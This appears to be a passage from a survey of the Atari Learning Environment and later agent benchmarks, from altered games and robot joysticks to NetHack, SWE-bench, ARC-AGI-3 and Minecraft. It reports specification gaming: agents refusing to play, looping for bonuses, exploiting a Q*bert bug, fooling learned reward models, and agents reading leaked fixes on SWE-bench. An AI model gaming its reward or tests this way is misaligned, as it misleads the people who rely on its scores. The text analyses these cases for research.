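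The reply is strongest where the change removes the source of reward. Agents earn most of their points in Kangaroo by punching monkeys and in Seaquest by shooting. Removing the enemies makes these games easier for a person who knows to reach the joey or rescue the divers, but it leaves the agents with almost nothing they have learned to do. Even PPO agents trained for 10 million frames on Kangaroo without enemies, or on Donkey Kong without barrels, scored zero. These variations are harder for agents because they have to find the reward by trial and error.

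Small details of an alteration also affect the result. PPO's score in Freeway fell from 31 to 8 when the cars were stopped on the road, but rose to 39 when they were stopped at the edge of the screen. A single altered version is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would cope with easier traffic in general.

The reply is weaker when researchers claim more than a high score. The 2015 DQN paper described the task as requiring agents to "generalize past experience to new situations", and phrases such as "human-level" suggest a human kind of competence. The recolouring tests refute that suggestion for the policies they tested. DQN could still be a general learning algorithm, because that depends on what it can learn when trained, and it learned most of the altered versions that Farebrother and colleagues gave it.

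Researchers typically trained and tested agents on the same version of each ALE game, so they had little to gain from making a policy adaptable. Later benchmarks such as Procgen address this by testing agents on newly generated levels. The 2025 study warns that agents may overfit to HackAtari's particular changes if it becomes popular, and that drops in performance are hard to compare without a common scale of difficulty.

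### A continuous joystick

Other experiments change only how the agent controls the game. The ALE's fixed list of 18 actions suits Q-learning, which needs a separate value for each action. Methods that output continuous quantities, such as the force on a robot's joint, could not use the ALE without modification. According to Farebrother and Castro, this divided the field, with Q-learning researchers concentrating on Atari and many others on simulated robots.

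The Continuous Arcade Learning Environment (CALE) lets the agent choose three numbers: how far to push the stick, in which direction, and how hard to press the fire button. The console recognises only nine stick positions, so CALE converts the numbers using a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the stick counts as "left" when it is more than halfway to the left. A stick pushed fully into a corner reaches only 0.71 on each axis, so a threshold of 0.9 makes diagonal moves impossible. The agent's performance fell as the threshold rose.

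Farebrother and Castro tested the continuous-control method Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) on 60 games with sticky actions. Overall, SAC did far worse than DQN after 200 million frames, and far worse than van Hasselt and colleagues' retuned Rainbow on Atari 100k. The results varied a lot by game. SAC beat DQN on Asteroids, Bowling and Centipede, roughly matched it on Pong, Boxing, Asterix and Ms. Pac-Man, and did worse on Breakout, Space Invaders and Bank Heist.

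The joystick is probably not the main reason for SAC's low scores, because a version of SAC that used the ordinary 18 actions did even worse. Researchers had spent years tuning DQN and Rainbow for Atari but had not tuned SAC for it. SAC also began training biased towards pushing right, and it had to handle all 18 joystick events even in Breakout, where DQN chooses among four. The comparison is good evidence that a method's ranking depends on the benchmark it was developed on. It is less useful for studying fine control, because pushing the joystick more precisely has no extra effect on the game.

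### A robot at the joystick

In the ordinary ALE, the game waits while the agent decides what to do. For *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that plays with a real Atari joystick, in a game that doesn't wait. Three motors move the stick and press the button, and a camera films a small screen. The game runs in the ALE on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and continues at 60 frames a second whether or not the agent is ready. The system costs less than $1,000 to build.

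The agent also gets its reward through the camera. Square markers beside the game picture indicate a reward of 1, 0 or −1, so the robot uses the same reward clipping as DQN.

The robot takes about 165 milliseconds to respond to something on the screen, not counting the time a large network might need to choose an action. This delay is similar to a person's reaction time. It lasts about ten frames of the game, roughly 30 times the average delay from sticky actions. The agent is a relative of DQN adapted for this setting. For instance, its network receives a summary of its recent actions as well as the picture, which helps when the effects of those actions have yet to appear.

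The agent used the same settings throughout and learned on all six games the team tried: Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. The team ran each game at least four times, for five and a half hours per run, totaling about 145 hours without human intervention. This kind of agent can therefore learn despite delay and camera noise. The team did not vary the two separately, so it is unclear from these results how many points the agent loses to each.

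Javed and colleagues then moved trained policies to a second robot built to the same design. The policies did worse on all six games, especially where timing was important. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. The games, rewards and pictures were the same, and the robots had only tiny mechanical differences. Performance improved on the two games where the team let the agent continue learning on the new robot.

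The team has not yet tested agents that trained for hundreds of millions of frames in the ordinary emulator, so nobody knows how much of its score an agent like Rainbow would keep with a real joystick and a ten-frame delay.

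## Cases of agents gaining points without playing as intended

An agent can also score well on an unaltered game by playing in a way that nobody wanted, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as getting reward by a route that works but that the designers did not intend. In an Atari game, it isn't always clear whose intention counts, because the game's programmers, the researchers who turned its score into a reward and a child playing at home might all want different things.

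Some Atari agents have avoided losing points by not playing. Others have found a loop or a bug that keeps giving them points. A few, whose rewards came from a model trained on human judgements, have exploited that model's mistakes.

### Refusing to play

The earliest cases date from the ALE's introduction. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, a player that did nothing scored higher than any of Bellemare and colleagues' learning agents. To win a point in Tennis, an agent has to serve, reach the ball and return it, and it loses nearly every rally until it can do all three. Standing still is therefore better than almost anything it will find by trying slightly different moves.

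Under human-normalised scoring, a Tennis agent that never serves is rated at more than 150% of human performance. It scores 0, while in DeepMind's reference scores random play loses by about 24 points and the human tester lost by 8 or 9. A score of 0 in Double Dunk converts to an even higher percentage, because the tester barely beat random play there.

A Tennis match also never ends if nobody serves. The ALE's designers therefore let experimenters stop a game after a fixed number of frames, citing Tennis as their example. In their own tests, they set the limit at 18,000 frames, or five minutes. A time limit ends the match but gives the agent no reason to serve. Toromanoff and colleagues argued for dropping the limit, partly because agents learned to do nothing in Tennis even with it. They describe the same problem in Pitfall!, where an agent exploring at random loses far more points than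 it gains. Some of the scores just below zero reported for that game probably come from agents that had learned to avoid losing points.

In Tennis, doing nothing is a poor result even by the game's own score, since a competent player would win points. The reward is reasonable, but an agent has to lose many points before it can learn to win any.

### Loops that pay a little

In Bank Heist, the player drives around a maze of streets robbing banks. Toromanoff and colleagues' agent learned that a bonus reappeared whenever it changed level, so it collected the bonus repeatedly until the game timed out. They found very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. The agents learned these loops quickly and repeated them for the rest of training.

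Discounting and reward clipping both make a loop attractive. Suppose a loop earns one point every 20 decisions. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying in it forever is worth

$$\frac{0.99^{20}}{1-0.99^{20}} \approx 4.5$$

Now suppose the next level is 100 decisions away, gives 1,000 points on arrival and has an equally good loop. Clipping cuts the 1,000 points to 1, so leaving is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ × (1 + 4.5), or about 2, and the agent does better by staying. Without clipping, leaving would be worth about 368. Toromanoff and colleagues suspected a similar problem in Kangaroo, where the agent collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the second. They also blamed poor exploration, because an agent can't learn the value of a level it has never seen.

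In Bowling, the agent learned to avoid strikes and spares and knock the pins down one at a time, because the researchers had clipped the rewards in a way that made several small ones worth more than one large one. This lowered its actual game score.

The loops also kept scores down, so someone who saw only the results table would have thought the Bank Heist agent was an ordinary weak player.

### Two strange ways to play Q\*bert

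The most striking Atari exploits came from an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s that Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used in *Back to Basics*. Each round, the program makes 798 copies of a network, adds random noise to each copy's 1.7 million weights and has each copy play one game. It then averages the changes in the best 50 copies, counting the highest scorers more heavily, and starts the next round from the result. The method uses only each game's final score, without clipping.

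In Q\*bert, enemies chase the player around a pyramid of cubes. One agent gathered some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was beside it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could keep doing this.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues had let each training episode continue after a death so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. Under DQN's rule, a lost life counts as the end of the episode, so an agent would have had little reason to learn this strategy.

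Another agent completed the first level and then hopped from cube to cube, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the second level. The platforms started to blink and the score rose rapidly, reaching nearly a million by the time limit, about fifty times the human score in the first DQN paper. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why.

The trick didn't work reliably. The researchers tested the same network in 30 games that differed only in the number of idle moves at the start. It scored low in 22 of them, so its median score was also low. Their three longest training runs with the standard settings averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points on Q\*bert. The first average must come from the agent that exploited the bug, because eight scores of nearly a million, averaged over 30 games, account for almost all of it.

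### Rewards learned from people

Most tasks outside games don't come with a score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested a way to train agents without one, using seven Atari games and several simulated robots. They hid the score from the agent and showed people pairs of clips of its play, each one or two seconds long. The people picked the better clip in each pair, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. The agent then trained on the reward model's output.

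If the model's predicted rewards add up to $R_1$ over the first clip and $R_2$ over the second, it predicts that a person will prefer the first clip with probability

$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

Totals of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the model until these predictions fit the choices people made.

Atari games suited this work because the researchers could still see the real score, so they could check how well an agent was playing while it pursued a different goal. They could also replace the human judge with a program that always preferred the clip with more points, which let them run large experiments without needing people to compare clips.

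In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model was therefore trained only on early, clumsy play and learned only part of what mattered. In Pong, this sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally went on endlessly. Agents did better when the comparisons continued throughout training.

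In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested this more directly on nine games. They took the reward model from their most successful run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent didn't do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still being trained, even though a finished model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in H.E.R.O., Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose during training while the real score collapsed.

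Timing was part of the problem, since the models were fairly accurate over a thousand steps but less so over 25. For instance, if a model assigns reward slightly before the agent picks up an object, the agent could hover nearby and collect the reward repeatedly.

Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary episodes of this kind when the comparisons continued during training. Once an agent starts to use an exploit, the judge sees clips of it and marks them down, and the reward model learns to stop rewarding it. A person would need about nine hours to make all 6,800 comparisons. The results with frozen reward models are good evidence that agents will exploit a fixed learned reward. The evidence that continued feedback prevents lasting exploits is weaker, because it comes from nine games and mostly from simulated judges.

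Human judges also introduced errors. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent sometimes benefited from missing the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

In Seaquest, the agent never learned to surface for oxygen, even with a simulated judge. Ibarz and colleagues had replaced the signal that a game was over with a small penalty, and the agent gained more by staying underwater to shoot than it lost when the oxygen ran out. It scored about 500 points, compared with 12,400 for the same learning algorithm trained on the real score.

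### The boat race was not an Atari game

The best-known case of specification gaming comes from outside the ALE, though it is often mistaken for an ALE result. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

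OpenAI ran the CoastRunners experiment on Universe, its own software for training agents on games and other programs, as part of an internal benchmark of racing games. A screenshot caption in OpenAI's account describes a web game, and the account doesn't mention Atari or the ALE. Dharna and colleagues nevertheless call CoastRunners an Atari game and list it among the games in the ALE. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), which accompanies a book on the value alignment problem, also calls it an Atari game.

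CoastRunners is therefore not evidence about the ALE, although the agent went wrong because it was trained on the game's own score, a practice the ALE had helped make standard. OpenAI could easily have adopted that practice without Atari, since the score is usually the only number a game provides. The case also differs from the loops in Bank Heist and Kangaroo because going in circles earned more points than playing as intended. Among the ALE cases, the Q\*bert bug is the most similar to CoastRunners.

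### How an exploit can pass for progress

Researchers using the ALE usually train the agent on the game score and measure the result with the same score, so an exploit that raises the score looks like an improvement in the results table. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found their Q\*bert exploits by watching the agents play, and they listed the bug's "unprecedented high scores" among the paper's contributions. In the abstract, they describe exploiting the environment as one of the strengths of evolution strategies.

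Scores can raise suspicion of an exploit, but some critics are nearly right that only watching the agent play can reveal one. Toromanoff and colleagues calculated that a published score on Atlantis was impossible in the time allowed. On Q\*bert, a standard deviation of 433,050 points around an average of 263,242 is also suspicious. But neither figure shows what the agent did, and a low score in Bank Heist gives no sign of a loop.

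A second measure that the agent doesn't train on would help reveal such cases. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test worlds based on this idea, each a grid of at most ten squares by ten. The agent receives a reward, while a hidden performance function measures how well it does what the designers wanted. The designers deliberately made the two differ in four of the eight problems.

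One of the four copies the CoastRunners problem. A boat should sail clockwise around a track, and it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It can also earn these points by stepping off a tile and straight back on. Over an episode of 100 moves, this earns 150 points, minus one point per move, for a total of 50. Leike and colleagues set up the track so that sailing around it properly earns the same total. Only the hidden measure distinguishes the two, because it counts clockwise progress minus anticlockwise progress, which is zero for the boat that steps back and forth. Subtracting 3 points whenever the boat leaves a tile backwards would cancel the points it gains by stepping back on.

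Another world has tomato plants that need watering. The agent earns reward for each plant that looks watered, and it can make all of them look watered by putting a bucket over its head. The hidden measure counts only the plants that are actually watered.

Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow and A2C, a relative of A3C, on these gridworlds. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden measure, as expected, since neither algorithm can learn about a goal that its reward leaves out. Leike and colleagues concede that the test can look unfair, and ask how an agent is supposed to know that stepping back and forth is not "an equally valid way to get reward". They answer that designers of real systems will also leave things out of the reward, and that agents could be built to infer what the designers meant. More recently, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*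 (2026) and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) both test language models on the gridworlds.

The hidden measure works only if somebody knows what to measure. The boat race was easy to design because OpenAI had already published the exploit, but nobody was looking for blinking platforms in Q\*bert. Even so, counting completed levels would have exposed both Q\*bert agents, because one stopped trying to finish levels and the other was stuck between the first and second. For many games, researchers could have read this count from the console's memory and recorded it alongside the score.

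### Exploit or skill?

Many players would say these agents did nothing wrong. The usual aim of an Atari game is a high score, and people have long looked for easy ways to get one. In the arcade version of Asteroids, experts left a rock or two floating and shot flying saucers as they appeared, which let them play for hours on one coin. Q\*bert players also commonly lure an enemy off the pyramid, although they normally escape on a floating disc. The agent lured the enemy off without using a disc, lost a life and then earned it back.

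Researchers have also admired surprising play when they liked the result. Mnih and colleagues presented DQN's tunnel behind the bricks in Breakout as a sign of long-term strategy. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) compare exploits with Move 37, a move no human would have recommended, which helped DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo win in 2016. A brilliant move and an exploited bug can both be unexpected, and both increase the agent's reward. Leike and colleagues argue that an agent can tell them apart only by understanding what its user wants.

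Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, acknowledges that people can mostly recognise reward hacking when they see it, but proposes a stricter test. An agent is reward hacking if it pursues a proxy, such as a game's score, beyond the range of behaviour where the proxy and the true objective are correlated, and so does worse on the true objective. In ordinary play of Q\*bert, people who score more also finish more levels, but the agent that kept jumping off the pyramid gained points without finishing levels. Applying the test still requires someone to decide that finishing levels is the true objective, since the agent played well if the aim is only to score points.

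The players' defence works well for that agent, which stayed within the rules and found a trade that most people would miss. It works less well for the bug that made the platforms blink and gave the agent a million points. The ALE's designers wanted to use scores to measure whether a method could learn many different games. Points from a fault in one cartridge might delight a person chasing a record, but they are weak evidence of that ability, especially when the same network failed to get them in 22 games out of 30. The defence doesn't apply to the agents that did not serve in Tennis or circled for a small bonus in Bank Heist, because they also scored badly.

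Some agents play poorly without gaming the score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues' Seaquest agent dived to the seabed, fired left and right, and died when its oxygen ran out. It had found an easy way to score a few points and never improved on it. In River Raid, agents shoot fuel containers for points when collecting the fuel would let them fly for longer. A person watching these agents would probably call them short-sighted, although there is no sharp line between a short-sighted policy and a loop that collects small rewards.

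### How common was it?

These cases don't show how often Atari agents behaved this way. Researchers write up an exploit because it is funny or alarming, and they rarely say how many agents they watched before finding it. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 stories partly because they were surprising, and note that such accounts mostly circulate informally. This selection makes exploits look more common than they are, but most published Atari scores come without any description of the play, so many exploits may have gone unnoticed.

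A few of the papers give partial counts. Bellemare and colleagues named three of 55 games in which doing nothing was best. Toromanoff and colleagues named five games with loops out of the 61 they trained on, but they ran most games only once, and agents in a second run might have found a loop elsewhere or missed one of these. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained on eight games and reported a bug in one. These counts cover different algorithms and behaviours, so they cannot be combined into a rate. To estimate one, researchers would have to agree in advance on what counts as an exploit, then watch a random sample of trained agents on every game, including those with unremarkable scores.

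## Comparison with later benchmarks for agents

By 2018 researchers had documented most of the ALE's weaknesses. The games were deterministic unless researchers added randomness, agents were trained and tested on the same version of each game, no game included other players that learned or cooperated, and an agent could score points while ignoring the rest of the game. Several later benchmarks fixed some of these weaknesses. Procgen generates new levels, StarCraft II and Dota 2 are competitive strategy games with human opponents, and NetHack is a long dungeon game drawn in text characters.

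A second group of benchmarks tests agents built on language models, which have been trained on text from much of the internet before they attempt the task. In SWE-bench Verified, the agents repair real software. In ARC-AGI-3, they play small games without instructions, and in Minecraft, an open-ended building game, they can work towards defeating a dragon.

| Benchmark | Who made the tasks | When the reward comes | What is held out | How soon agents succeeded |
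|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE (2013) | Commercial game programmers | Every few actions in most games | 50 games at first, later usually none | Seven years to pass the human tester on all 57 games |
| StarCraft II (2017) | Blizzard | End of the match, or a running score | Human opponents | Two years to the top human league |
| Dota 2 (no public benchmark) | Valve | Often, under a scheme OpenAI designed | Human opponents | World champions beaten in 2019 |
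| Procgen (2019) | OpenAI researchers | Depends on the game | Newly generated levels | Gradual gains, no clear end point |
| NetHack (2020) | Volunteer programmers | Frequent points, one very distant goal | A new dungeon each game | Six years to a win by a language model |
| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | Open-source programmers | Once, when the tests run | Nothing, since the tasks are public | Set aside by OpenAI after 18 months |
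| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | ARC Prize | On finishing a level | Unpublished games | Less than a year |
| Minecraft's dragon | Mojang | Once, at the end | A random world | Four years after researchers named it as a goal |

### New levels in Procgen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of sixteen platform, maze and shooting games. A program generates each level, varying the layout, scenery and enemy positions. Agents trained on 500 levels of a game for 200 million steps, then played levels drawn from the full range, almost all of them new. Procgen was designed to separate training from testing, whereas ALE researchers could stop setting games aside for testing without anyone objecting.

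Agents trained on few levels did well on those levels but much worse on new ones. In some games, they needed about 10,000 training levels to close the gap. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as in an Atari game. These agents got far through the sequence but learned almost nothing that helped on other levels. This supports the evidence from altered Atari games that a rising score can come from a policy that works only on the version of the game it was trained on.

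Procgen also does without a human reference player. Its normalised score is

$$\frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest score an agent could realistically get and $R_{\min}$ is what an agent learns to score without seeing the screen. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin at the end of a level is worth 10 points and a blind agent averages about 5. An agent that averages 8 therefore gets 0.6, however good or bad anybody's games tester was.

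New levels don't remove every shortcut an agent can learn. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they ran to the end of the level and often ignored the coin. Every training level had rewarded going right as much as getting the coin.

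### Opponents and teammates

DeepMind and Blizzard released a free interface to StarCraft II in 2017. Players gather minerals, build an army and fight an opponent whose base they cannot see until they scout it. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the interface, reports that variants of the Atari agent A3C trained on the full game never learned to beat the easiest built-in opponent. When the reward depended only on winning or losing, the most successful agent avoided losing by lifting its buildings into the air and moving them out of range. When the reward was the game's running score, agents left their workers mining and built nothing. Both behaviors resemble those of Atari agents that avoided serving in Tennis or circled for small bonuses.

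DeepMind's AlphaStar reached StarCraft II's Grandmaster league in 2019, ranking above 99.8% of ranked players. It first learned to imitate about 971,000 human games. It then trained in a league of agents, because an agent that plays only against its latest self can forget how to beat old strategies as it learns to beat new ones. Some agents in the league were trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. The ALE didn't require this kind of training because Atari opponents don't adapt.

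In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, and a match takes about 45 minutes. OpenAI trained its system, OpenAI Five, for ten months with PPO, the algorithm that it had also tested on Atari games. To make the five agents cooperate, it blended each one's reward with the team's average:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is what agent *i* earned and $\bar{\rho}$ is the team average. Suppose one agent earns 10 and the other four earn nothing. With τ at 0.3, that agent receives 7.6 and each teammate receives 0.6. With τ at 1, all five receive 2, and no agent gains by taking points from a teammate. OpenAI raised τ during training.

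OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public, though with only 17 of Dota 2's 117 characters. Dharna and colleagues describe AlphaStar and OpenAI Five as part of a period that DQN began. That description fits their learning methods, but both systems received lists of units and their properties instead of pixels, and their training cost far more than a university could afford.

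Few other groups could do similar work, and OpenAI did not release its Dota 2 set-up as a benchmark. Researchers used StarCraft II mostly through smaller tasks, especially the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge of 2019, in which each unit in a skirmish is a separate agent with a limited view. It became a standard test of cooperation but, like the original ALE, it let agents do well without observing the game. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) found that in many of its battles a policy that knew only how much time had passed could win a fair share of the time. They added random starting positions and unit types, much as Machado and colleagues had added sticky actions to the ALE.

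### NetHack

Facebook's AI researchers released the NetHack Learning Environment in 2020. It is based on NetHack, a 1987 game that generates a new dungeon for every playthrough. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom, carry it back up and offer it to a god, and death is permanent. The game therefore combines Procgen's variety with a goal much further away than the first key in Montezuma's Revenge. It runs fast on an ordinary computer because it draws its world in text characters.

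A NetHack competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 ranked agents by how often they ascended, and then by their median score. None ascended, so the median score decided the ranking. NetHack gives 50 points for each new dungeon level and four for each experience point, so killing one monster worth 20 experience points adds more than going down a level. Some of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels to fight weak monsters in relative safety, which earned points but did little to help them get the amulet. Hand-written programs took the top places, and the best of them had a median score about three times that of the best neural network.

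By 2020, bots had beaten NetHack only twice, according to *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026). One of the wins was by SWAGGINZZZ, which predicted the game's random numbers and manipulated them in its favour. The developers later patched the exploit.

*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won the game on 21 September 2026, on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns. In January, Kenny had thought that success would depend on a carefully handmade harness, the software that connects a model to a task by passing it observations, memory and tools, but GPT-6 Astra wrote its own harness. The test was open-book, and the model could consult even NetHack's source code. It also played a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, and one win in three attempts doesn't establish how often it would succeed.

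Ryan and colleagues work at Antithesis, which sells bug-finding software, and their article promotes its product. They report that the company's search finds a winning path in nearly 80% of randomly generated games within five minutes. The search is more like the ALE's 2013 search agents than a person playing with one life, because it can try many continuations of a game and keep the one that worked.

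### Why none of them replaced the ALE

Procgen, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and NetHack each lacked something that had made the ALE convenient. AI researchers made Procgen's games, so the games lacked the independence that the ALE's designers valued, and no agent made them famous. StarCraft II and Dota 2 were famous but too expensive to use in full. NetHack took little compute to run and was very hard, but it is a single game, so a method that does well on it may not be general.

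The ALE also still had more published scores and ready-made code than its rivals. Machado and colleagues' sticky actions and Farebrother and Castro's continuous joystick fixed some of the ALE's faults while keeping this advantage. By the time NetHack was well known as a benchmark, many researchers who wanted harder problems were moving to language models, which left fewer people to work on the ALE's closest rivals.

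### SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench Verified consists of a bug report or request from a real Python project and the project's code at the time. The agent edits the code, and a program then runs two sets of tests. The first set failed until the project's programmers fixed the code themselves, and the second passed even before their fix and should still pass. The agent succeeds only if every test passes, so the reward is a single yes or no after work that may take hours.

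Princeton researchers published SWE-bench in 2023 with 2,294 tasks. Some task descriptions were too vague to act on, and some tests rejected good solutions. OpenAI had 93 programmers check a sample of the tasks, and in August 2024 it worked with the original team to release the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about a third of them. Companies soon quoted their percentage at nearly every model launch, as DeepMind's papers had once quoted a median score over 57 Atari games.

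Agents also found a shortcut in SWE-bench Verified. In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported that some had searched a project's stored history and found the later fix, which the benchmark's makers had failed to remove. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI gave two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

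Faulty tests, like the ALE's stuck emulator in Battle Zone, can be repaired, but a model's exposure to solutions during training is harder to undo. DQN started each game with random weights, so it could not have encountered the solution beforehand. A language model trained on public code may have encountered both the bug report and the repair, in which case a high score reflects an unknown mix of programming skill and memory.

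### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation, designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how well an agent handles unfamiliar tasks. The agent plays a small grid-based game without being told the rules or the goal, and has to work out both by acting. ARC Prize also holds out some games for testing, a practice that Atari researchers gradually abandoned. Unlike the held-out Atari games, these are unpublished, so researchers cannot tune their agents on them.

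ARC-AGI-3 remained a hard test for less than a year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% on the semi-private games and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. An agent like DQN has no comparable way to write down how a game works after a few minutes of play.

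The 99.9% came from a harness that preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, the same model scored 62.7%. The run with the standard harness also cost more, at $26,000 compared with $19,000. The 37-point difference in score is larger than the effect of most of the Atari settings that Machado and colleagues criticized.

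Differences between harnesses also make models harder to compare. A Hacker News commenter, intenex, noticed that the scorecard listed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8%, while a note on it gave an estimate of about 30% with the other harness. The gap between 7.8% and the newer model's 99.9% therefore reflects a change of harness as well as a change of model. The improvement is still very large on either harness, at 55 points on the standard one and about 70 on the other.

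### Pokémon, Minecraft and other long games

Bellemare and colleagues had expected researchers to move from the Atari to Nintendo's consoles, and in 2025 they did so with language models. Anthropic livestreamed Claude playing Pokémon Red in February, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May after hundreds of hours, compared with a few dozen for a person. The games have no useful running score, so viewers measured progress by counting badges and towns. Each project also used its own harness. An independent engineer built Gemini's, which read the map from the console's memory and passed it to the model as text. These differences in harness made it hard to tell how much of any difference in progress came from the model.

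Other groups tried to standardise evaluation. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) offered ten popular games from the 1990s. The best model completed 0.48% of the benchmark in real time and 1.6% in a version that pauses while the model computes its next action, according to OpenCV's summary. Scores this low made it hard to compare models, the same problem that Pitfall! posed for exploration bonuses. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put six games behind an interface modelled on Gym. Researchers can switch the harness's aids for perception, memory and reasoning on or off to measure what each contributes.

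Scores then rose quickly. Chen (2026), *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that within months, leading models went from barely winning this card game to winning over 90% of the time at its easiest setting and up to 20% at its hardest. According to Notebookcheck, GPT-6 Astra also finished the three-dimensional puzzle game Portal, with the game frozen while the model was thinking.

Minecraft has been a research problem longer than any of the other games. Researchers first asked agents to mine a diamond, which DreamerV3 learned to do from scratch. In 2022 the Minecraft test suite MineDojo listed defeating the Ender Dragon, starting with no items, as one of its most ambitious goals. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four copies of Google's model did this in October 2026, in 27 hours and 14 minutes.

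Each agent played by writing a short JavaScript program, such as one to walk somewhere and mine all the iron nearby, then running it and reading the text it returned before writing the next. The agents did not see the screen or press keys. Their only instruction about the game was to defeat the dragon by any means survival mode allowed. Ten minutes in, one agent proposed a division of labour, and a minute later another replied with a different one.

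To find the dragon's lair, an agent threw two "eyes of ender", which fly towards the nearest underground stronghold, from different places. It measured each flight every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the two lines crossed. That point was 1.3 kilometres away and 43 metres from the right room. The dragon delayed the team for nearly 14 hours, mostly because crystals on top of tall pillars kept healing it. After about 21 hours, an agent noticed the healing and worked out that they could climb stacked dirt and punch the crystals.

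The agents wrote 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error, and died 605 times. At Google's introductory list price, the run cost about $520 up to the win. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had help. The programming library revealed blocks hidden behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, the game was on its Easy setting, and the model knew a great deal about Minecraft from its training. They describe only one run, so it is unclear how often the method would work.

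Two hobby projects had reported killing the dragon a few weeks earlier. One gave the model 37 ready-made tools to call, and the other used a fixed world where no monsters attacked. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* covered a different test that September, a 141-hour run that went less smoothly, though the model still got further than any other AI system had. As with Pokémon, the results depend too much on the tools to rank the models by any of these runs.

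### AtariBench: language models return to the Atari

The Atari games remained useful for testing whether these models can follow fast movement. *Atari-GPT* (Waytowich, White and colleagues, 2024) found that models with vision beat random play but did worse than people and trained agents. The models also took two to seven seconds to answer, while the console draws 60 frames a second.

*AtariBench*, from November 2026, removes the time pressure by pausing the game while the model chooses an action. Its makers picked 20 games, including Breakout, Seaquest and Q\*bert, in which motion matters and a person who knows the rules could work out the controls and scoring from a 30-second clip. Each model plays every game ten times, for 30 seconds a run, without sticky actions. The software repeats each action for three frames, which the paper counts as ten actions a second. That assumes 30 frames a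 second, half the console's real rate, so a run may cover only 15 seconds of play on an Atari.

At each turn the model receives instructions for the game, the current picture, its last three turns and the last three turns that brought a reward. It also receives a text notice when it scores or loses a life. It then writes a short thought and chooses one to ten actions. This is far more guidance than DQN had. For example, a model playing Seaquest can read what the divers are for.

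Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the language models, and random play was near the bottom. The researchers also ran agents that others had trained for individual games with an algorithm related to PPO. These specialists were available for 16 of the 20 games and ranked first on 14 of those 16. They still played better than the general models, but each had practised one game at length, while the language models had only the instructions and a few seconds of experience.

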